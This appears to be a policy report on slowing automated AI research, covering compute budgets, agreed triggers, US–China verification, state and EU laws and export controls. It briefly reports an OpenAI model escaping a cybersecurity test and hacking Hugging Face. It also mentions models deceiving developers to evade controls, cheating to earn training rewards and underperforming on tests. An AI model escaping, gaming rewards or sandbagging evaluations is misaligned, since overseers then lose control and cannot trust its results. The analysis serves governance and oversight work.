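Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States can accept losing some of this lead. Its larger advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers a lead of several years. If Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need about 2.4 years to reach today's American level.

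That advantage would shrink but remain under a strict limit on research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9. If American companies could use only 20% of theirs for research while Chinese companies used 60%, the United States would still have three times as much research compute (1.8 against 0.6). This comparison overstates the American lead, because several rival companies would share the 1.8. If five shared it equally, each would have 0.36, less than a single Chinese national project that combined all 0.6. Still, the United States could tolerate a moderate slowdown even if Kokotajlo's argument were not entirely right.

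### The Institute for Progress proposal

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, define pacing as the capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research. Under their proposal, written for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), the government would encourage companies to move resources out of that research if it passed a danger threshold. Lifland and colleagues instead define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a chosen level of capability appear. Under the IFP proposal, a company could still reach that level by safer methods.

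Fist and colleagues count any use of AI to speed up AI research as automated AI research, so the term already covers much ordinary work at the leading companies. They would restrict only the activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm. They leave open whether to identify these activities by speed, by intended capabilities, or in some other way. The table pairs the dangers they describe with measurements they want companies to publish. The pairings and thresholds are only illustrations, since the proposal gives no numbers.

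| Danger | Measurement | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New ways to attack arrive before defences | Speed at which a company's models improve | Three times the 2024 pace |
| Developers lose control of their systems | How often people review AI-run research | A week of experiments with no human review |
| One company gains too much power | Gap between internal and public models | Internal models six months ahead |

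The Institute for Progress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, set the thresholds. CAISI would consult American and foreign AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. Its guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of research are less risky, and how to divide resources between making models more capable and keeping them under control.

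Passing a threshold would not stop anything automatically. It would lead the government and the companies to consider moving compute and staff, following plans that they had written in advance and that would keep the companies commercially viable. The resources could go to several places:

- Chips could serve more customers, and engineers could build applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.
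- Researchers could work on alignment and on better ways to monitor and control AI systems.
- Both could help society withstand new AI capabilities, for example by finding and fixing software flaws or preparing for engineered pandemics.

Companies might relabel their work as alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The same system on the same chips could therefore switch between the two jobs within minutes. Guidelines would have to depend on the purpose of the experiments, which takes more judgment to assess than the number of chips.

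The financial incentives also look too small. The Institute for Progress suggests contracts that subsidise compute for alignment teams, and wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or more than $100 million a day, which is more than that minimum for CAISI for a whole year. Moving a large share of a company's compute to alignment work would take a legal requirement, or an agreement among companies that would each rather slow down together than race.

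Fist and colleagues chose a mild approach because they wanted policies that would be useful even if the dangers proved small, would not punish cautious companies or countries, and would be hard for officials to abuse. Even at the pace they propose, AI research might advance much faster than it does today. In August, when Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, they did not think automation justified intervention. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed makes it more likely that their condition for intervening is now met, but nobody can say whether it is without agreed thresholds.

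### A budget for research compute

Kokotajlo's own suggestion is to immediately require the largest AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research. He expects the rule to slow progress by 25–50% and to make AI slightly cheaper, because more chips would serve customers. He stresses that he has not worked out the details.

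The figures for 2025 are close to his guess. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports, a research share of 60%. That share may have fallen since. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about 15 times its 2025 level and its compute spending at about six times. Customers were probably using a larger share of its compute, unless the company was earning much more from each chip.

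Suppose a company with 100 units of compute has to cut its research share from 60% to 20%, and its total compute triples each year.

| | Total compute | Research under the rule | Research without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Rule begins | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| One year later | 300 | 60 | 180 |
| Two years later | 900 | 180 | 540 |

Research compute returns to its old level after a year. It remains a third of what it would have been without the rule, but it grows as fast as before, so the rule delays it by only one year. In general, if research's share of total compute falls from *a* to *b* and total compute grows *g*-fold a year, the delay is log(*a*/*b*) / log(*g*) years. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently has, the delay is about nine and a half months. Better algorithms would shorten it further.

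A government that wanted to hold research compute at 20 units would have to lower the share to 6.7% after one year and 2.2% after two, or cap the amount directly. A fixed 20% share also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, because every five they add allow one more for research. Those purchases would enlarge the compute overhang.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 25–50% slowdown is plausible for the first year. If labour and experiments matter equally, cutting research compute from 50% to 20% of the total makes algorithms improve about 37% more slowly (1 − 1/√2.5). Once AI systems do all the research, the cut also shrinks the workforce, because those systems run on the same chips, and progress would be 60% slower. The rule would therefore slow progress most when governments most needed it to, unless they had already let growth in total compute cancel out the cut.

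### Triggers agreed in advance

Vitalik Buterin proposes that sceptics and people worried about AI agree now on triggers, meaning alarming events that would justify a slowdown. His examples, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, include super-pandemics, something involving "slaughterbots", and mass unemployment. A slowdown would require enough of these events to happen within an agreed period, and whichever side proved right would have a stronger claim to be heard. Fist and colleagues hope their thresholds could produce a similar compromise.

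Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep such a deal, because earlier red lines were rushed past "almost without a second thought". Events in 2026 partly support him. Alarm did lead Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to call for pacing after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July and other AI agents misbehaved. But in September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern and was making strong progress towards a full AI researcher by March 2028, though it added that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue.

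Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is similarly weak, because the company sets it and judges whether it has been crossed, and so could easily reinterpret it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, yet its business plan still depends on automating AI research.

A law could make a trigger harder to ignore. It could assign the measurement to an independent body and lower the research budget automatically unless Congress voted to stop the cut. A false alarm would then restrict research by default, so sceptics would want a high threshold and an expiry date. Kokotajlo would also have a court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions, since a president who could halt one company's research could use that power to help another.

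The measurement would have to be quick. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the boost AI gives to software engineers was doubling every five months. At that rate, if an investigation took eleven weeks, as METR's at Anthropic did, the boost would be about 40% above the trigger by the time the breach was confirmed. After a year of hearings and lawsuits, it would be more than five times the trigger.

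### Definitions, audits and moving abroad

A research budget needs a definition of research that covers more than training. A rule that capped training but not inference would leave automated researchers unrestricted, because a model that designs experiments or writes training code is doing inference. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. A rule that counted only final training runs would be even worse, because it would miss about 90% of OpenAI's research compute. The law would have to define research by its purpose and include experiments, synthetic data and the company's own use of AI agents. It would also have to cover sales to other AI developers, because otherwise two companies could do each other's research and count it as serving customers.

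A company's total compute is also open to dispute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on capacity that the developers may be unable to switch to research. If a company controls 100 units of compute and cloud partners serve its models on another 50, a 20% limit allows 20 units of research if the partners' chips are excluded and 30 if they are included. Companies would prefer the higher limit, but regulators could rule it out by counting only compute that the developer controls.

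Such a rule looks fairly easy to audit within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from a few cloud companies, so inspectors could get an independent total from those companies' bills. Google and Meta own their data centres, so inspectors would need access to their internal records. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because companies that lied would face legal action. It wants companies to publish how they divide their compute but does not recommend requiring this by law, though a compulsory budget would need such a requirement.

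A company might respond by moving its research abroad. It could not move much at first, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. But if compute triples each year, eight-ninths of the compute in use two years from now will come from chips that do not exist yet, and companies could install those anywhere. The law would therefore have to cover American companies overseas as well as foreign companies that use American data centres. Washington could also require similar limits as a condition of access to American chips. Researchers could still resign and join a foreign company, though they would be much less productive there without those chips.

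### Asking China to match

China first reacted to the companies' campaign by calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published in September. China would find it harder to dismiss a limit that the United States had already imposed on its own companies than an appeal from executives whose companies are ahead. The Institute for Progress proposes using the new US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. But it also proposes tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which would make the offer to cooperate look less sincere.

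Matching the American limit in the obvious way, with China also adopting 20%, would favour the United States too, raising its advantage in research compute from 3:1 to 9:1. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for equal amounts of research compute instead of equal percentages. If China stayed at its present 0.6, the United States would have to cut its research share to about 7%.

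## How far current laws and chip controls go

A limit on research compute would require a new act of Congress. Existing AI laws impose much weaker requirements on companies and were not designed for inspections by China. Negotiators would still have to start from the powers their governments already had.

A verified deal needs at least five things. Each government has to know where the AI chips are, see how companies use AI internally, and be able to stop a training run. Someone independent has to check what the companies report. Rival countries also have to accept matching duties, because no country is likely to hold back alone for long.

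| A deal needs | Closest existing policy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chips | US export licences and sellers' records | A register that includes chips inside the United States and China |
| Sight of internal research | California's regular summaries of risks from internal use | Training methods, experiments and the pace of progress |
| Power to stop a training run | US export controls, which can stop a release | Power over training itself |
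| Independent checks | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Auditors whom a foreign government would trust |
| Matching duties on rivals | The EU AI Act, for any company that sells in Europe | Duties on work that American and Chinese companies do at home |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, so they would not fill the last gap.

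### State and European laws

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. The US federal government has so far relied on an executive order and export controls.

| Policy | Who it covers | What it requires | AI used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Covered, but only by risk assessments and summaries |
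| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | As far as the audited framework covers it |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents | Disputed |
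| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that agree to take part | Government access up to 30 days before release | Not covered until the company plans a release |
| Commerce Department action, June 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrawal of two models | Not covered |

SB 53 is more useful for internal models than its reputation as a transparency law suggests. A large developer's framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk of a model evading human oversight. The company must also send the state's emergency office a summary of those risks, normally every three months. But the company writes the framework, and the state can't forbid an experiment that the framework allows. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on compute in 15 minutes. The law's threshold for training compute is also 100 times the level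 at which MIRI would ban training.

New York has already opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois requires outside audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. METR's October investigation depended on Anthropic's consent, whereas companies under a legal duty could not choose whether to be audited. However, the first Illinois audits are not due until 2028.

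Nobody has settled what auditors should receive, either. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a researcher said that to audit a model today he would rather have its weights than its training code and data, because more existing techniques work on weights. He was mostly worried about models that cheat to earn their training rewards, and companies themselves struggle to find this cheating in the data. One of Plan A's authors had the opposite intuition. An audit law could avoid the dispute by giving auditors all three.

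In July, an OpenAI model escaped during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. California counts an event as a critical safety incident if it causes catastrophic harm, or if someone dies or is injured because of stolen weights or a loss of control. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the OpenAI model injured nobody and escaped during a test, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

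The EU law may work better, since OpenAI did disclose the escape to the European AI Office as well as to the public. But LawAI's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", and the Act's wording gives some reason for doubt. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, says the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. Once a company sells such a model, it must also assess risks that stem from the model's development. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would have a fair argument that the Act did not apply.

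For models on the market, the EU has the strongest formal powers of any government discussed here. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, which makes it the closest thing to a shared rule. But Europe has few of the data centres where companies train frontier models, so the EU could cut a company off from its European customers without stopping the training.

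### Licensing in practice

The June order, Executive Order 14409, takes a voluntary approach. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, it sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and has the government work with industry to select "trusted partners" for early access to frontier models. Both processes take place inside government agencies. A federation fellow proposes independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the partners.

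The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but soon afterward, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

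The US government can therefore stop a release within days without waiting for Congress. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the administration has been more willing to confront AI companies than he expected, "for better or for worse", which gives him some hope. In *AI 2027*, his team's earlier scenario, the leading company captured the government instead.

Stopping a release does little about the danger Plan A is meant to control. An export control doesn't prevent an American company from training a model or using it in the United States, although sharing controlled technology with foreign staff can count as an export. The company's researchers can keep using a blocked model to build the next one. A treaty also could not rest on decisions like these, because neither the public nor China can see whether officials applied the same standard to every company.

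### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, independent verification organisations would examine AI companies and recommend changes. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says the draft did not force companies to follow them. However, an aide to Trahan said the version introduced in Congress would require companies to do whatever the verifiers thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. That would be much stronger than any power in the state laws.

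In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while still allowing laws on their deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that Congress can displace state laws immediately, but nobody has yet built the evaluation methods, the measures of self-improvement and loss of control, or the profession of certified assessors that would replace them. If the block began in early 2027, it would last until 2030. Illinois might then never carry out its first audits, and the scenario's deal would arrive with neither the state checks nor their replacements working.

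The July incidents prompted other proposals. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) lists two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. It also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who called for a ban on training runs, a verified agreement with China and mandatory disclosure of incidents.

Representative Ted Lieu wants the law to guarantee that someone can shut down a dangerous AI system. MINT Research (2026) reports that his office cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea. Sceptics mostly questioned who would use the power. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute pointed out that the cybersecurity agency expected to write the rules had no confirmed director. Other critics feared that a politicised Department of Homeland Security would shut down companies it disliked. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, replied that companies' commercial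 incentives are too strong to trust them with containment.

Both concerns are reasonable. Current law lacks a shutdown power, but officials would also need to know when to use one. At present, they would probably learn about a dangerous internal experiment from the company running it or from a victim.

### Export controls as leverage and as an obstacle

The United States limits China's access to advanced AI chips. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese developers have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it benefits from the policy. It also argues openly for keeping America ahead, and Beijing is likely to see that as the purpose of the controls, whatever their safety benefits.

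In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written for the AI Futures Project's blog before Plan A came out, Marsh is unsure whether chip controls help or hurt, and says opinions within the group vary. The controls deny China a lot of compute, which matters if the two countries end up racing. They also encourage smuggling and push China to make its own chips, both of which make a later deal harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than the entire secret project has in Plan A's covert-project branch. American policy has therefore helped create a supply of unrecorded chips that inspectors would have to find under a deal.

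Chip controls also have a mixed effect on bargaining. In the game of racing and restraint, a deal is worth 60 to each country. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 71 to the United States and 14 to China. Tighter controls that raised the American chance to 90% would cut the value of racing to 4.5 for China, so China would want a deal more. But they would raise it to 80.5 for the United States, which would then prefer a deal only if it thought the risk was above about 16%, instead of 11%. Tighter controls therefore make a deal easier to reach if China is the reluctant party, but harder if the United States is. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

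Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines because they delay China's own chip industry instead of encouraging it, though he adds that the overall push they give Chinese toolmakers might outweigh the delay in the long run. The United States could pair these controls with looser rules for chips that can prove their location. China would get more compute, and inspectors could later trace each chip it bought legally. Fist and colleagues would tighten controls on both chips and chipmaking machines, and they also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without China's cooperation.

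Congress has considered requiring exported chips to report their location. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted in 2025 that a House committee was looking to weaken the Chip Security Act by replacing continuous location checks with periodic ones. Trade groups still called the requirements "burdensome". Someone could move chips between periodic checks, but the checks would give inspectors a better starting count than they have now.

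The larger problem with a law that tracks only the chips sold abroad is that Washington would learn about China's data centres, but Beijing would learn nothing about America's, where most of the world's compute is. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander explains that Plan A tracks chips so that neither country has to trust the other, which requires both to know where all the chips are. Marsh proposes that the US government also register domestic chips, using its existing power to collect information under the Defense Production Act, and later check its register against a Chinese one.

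The United States tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen summit in November. It could have offered to relax them for hardware that China allowed it to track, but the summit produced no such exchange, and BigGo Finance reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. China therefore faced the burdens of American chip policy without an offer that would make a deal easier.

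### The wishlist for 2027

The scenario's section on 2027 includes a wishlist of policies the United States could adopt before any treaty. Kokotajlo's version in the 80,000 Hours interview includes a cap on research compute, chip tracking by the intelligence agencies, more AI expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and more openness about training. He also says the government should "either enforce or repeal" the export controls. This makes sense, because badly enforced controls antagonise China and feed a black market while keeping fewer chips out of China than well-enforced controls would.

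The AI Futures Project also wants to limit the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones they sell. Even 1a3orn, who objects to most of Plan A, likes this idea, because it would help the public understand AI and share in its benefits. It would also address a weakness of current law, which focuses on the point when a company releases a model.

A rule that let companies use a model privately for at most three months would weaken as research sped up. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, three months now bring nearly as much progress as six months did before October 2025. A limit based on a model's measured ability would weaken less, though companies could train models to do badly on the chosen tests.

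Companies could comply by not using their best models until they were ready to sell them, which would slow the feedback loop in AI research. Or they could release dangerous models sooner, which would help hackers and give Chinese companies more to distil. Earlier release would also conflict with the government's actions in June, when it widened the gap between private and public models by withdrawing two models from public use. A workable rule would therefore have to let a company keep a dangerous model private but restrict its use for AI research during that time.

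Whistleblower protection is the easiest item to adopt because California already has a version. SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for those reports. An engineer who noticed a secret training run might not be covered by these protections. Kokotajlo would also require companies to publish the principles they train their models to follow, and would give government auditors enough further detail to look for hidden loyalties.

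Governments can use this information only if they have people who understand it. Marsh proposes a temporary joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena AI companies. Agencies could borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, or set up a reserve of experts under the Defense Production Act. Government salaries are a serious obstacle to hiring, and political tests for new staff would further shrink the pool of candidates. Marsh accepts that a more capable government might misuse its knowledge to take control of the industry, but considers this a minor risk compared with leaving officials ignorant.

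The most valuable preparation may be equipment that converts a data centre to inference only. Marsh proposes paying for this equipment, testing it on small American sites, and then requiring new data centres to allow quick conversion. The government would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a rule for new American sites would cover most of the country's capacity within two years.

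Kokotajlo says the two countries could begin Plan A without this equipment by switching their chips off. He says a crash programme to build and equip new, transparent data centres would then take 6 to 18 months. He thinks even a public warning that the government might one day require such equipment could lead companies to start developing it. He would also like someone to build a device that lets a rival's AI search a data centre's records, report only whether the operator had broken the rules, and then be destroyed.

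### Small steps or a full plan

Supporters of small steps argue that nobody knows enough yet to choose a full plan. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes that the government first build its capacity to act and decide later what to do. Its measures include secure ways for companies to disclose information, whistleblower protections, channels between allied governments, and testing before release. It would also let regulators update definitions faster than legislators can. Faster updates matter for laws such as SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. As algorithms improve, a model trained with fewer operations could match one the law covers today, and its developer would fall outside the law.

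RAND recommends a similar strategy, which it calls "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now because the best policy is still unclear. The strategy includes tools for locating compute, technology for verifying possible agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A government that followed it would have several of the things a deal requires, although RAND isn't proposing Plan A, since its aim is partly to secure an American advantage.

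Krier's more basic objection to big plans is that societies do best by muddling through and learning from their mistakes, with precautions for a few dangers such as engineered pandemics. He argues that if companies had paused at GPT-2, an early and weak language model, people would understand AI much less than they do now. He also points out that outside audits, safety cases and tests for dangerous abilities already exist, although many people expected they never would.

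Plan A replies that it would pause only at the most capable level people can control, and that it allows ten years of trial and error, compared with a few months in a race. One commenter answered that the plan's compulsory openness would itself be a very big change to make at the start. That is true, but Krier weakens his own case by making an exception for pandemics. He accepts that trial and error is a bad method when one mistake could be catastrophic, so the disagreement is mostly about whether losing control of AI is such a case.

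Greenblatt takes a middle position. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says badly executed versions of Plan A "can bootstrap into better ones". He is talking about versions that keep verification and very strong transparency, so his remark supports only certain kinds of small steps. Publishing a company safety framework provides neither. A chip register, or a data centre that foreign inspectors can check, would come much closer.

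Kokotajlo doubts that ordinary reforms would change much. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. He says in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* that this matters but that "we're still in a race" afterwards. A company that has published its risks faces the same competitors as before. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, similarly says that the measures his company campaigned for, including transparency laws and export controls, "are not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible. He also warns that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses".

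The timetable is the main reason to take this criticism seriously. New York's reporting duties begin in 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. Small steps could still save time if governments chose the ones that take longest to prepare, but most current laws require companies to produce documents instead. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in June with just an order, but it would take time to train thousands of inspectors or develop and test a conversion kit.
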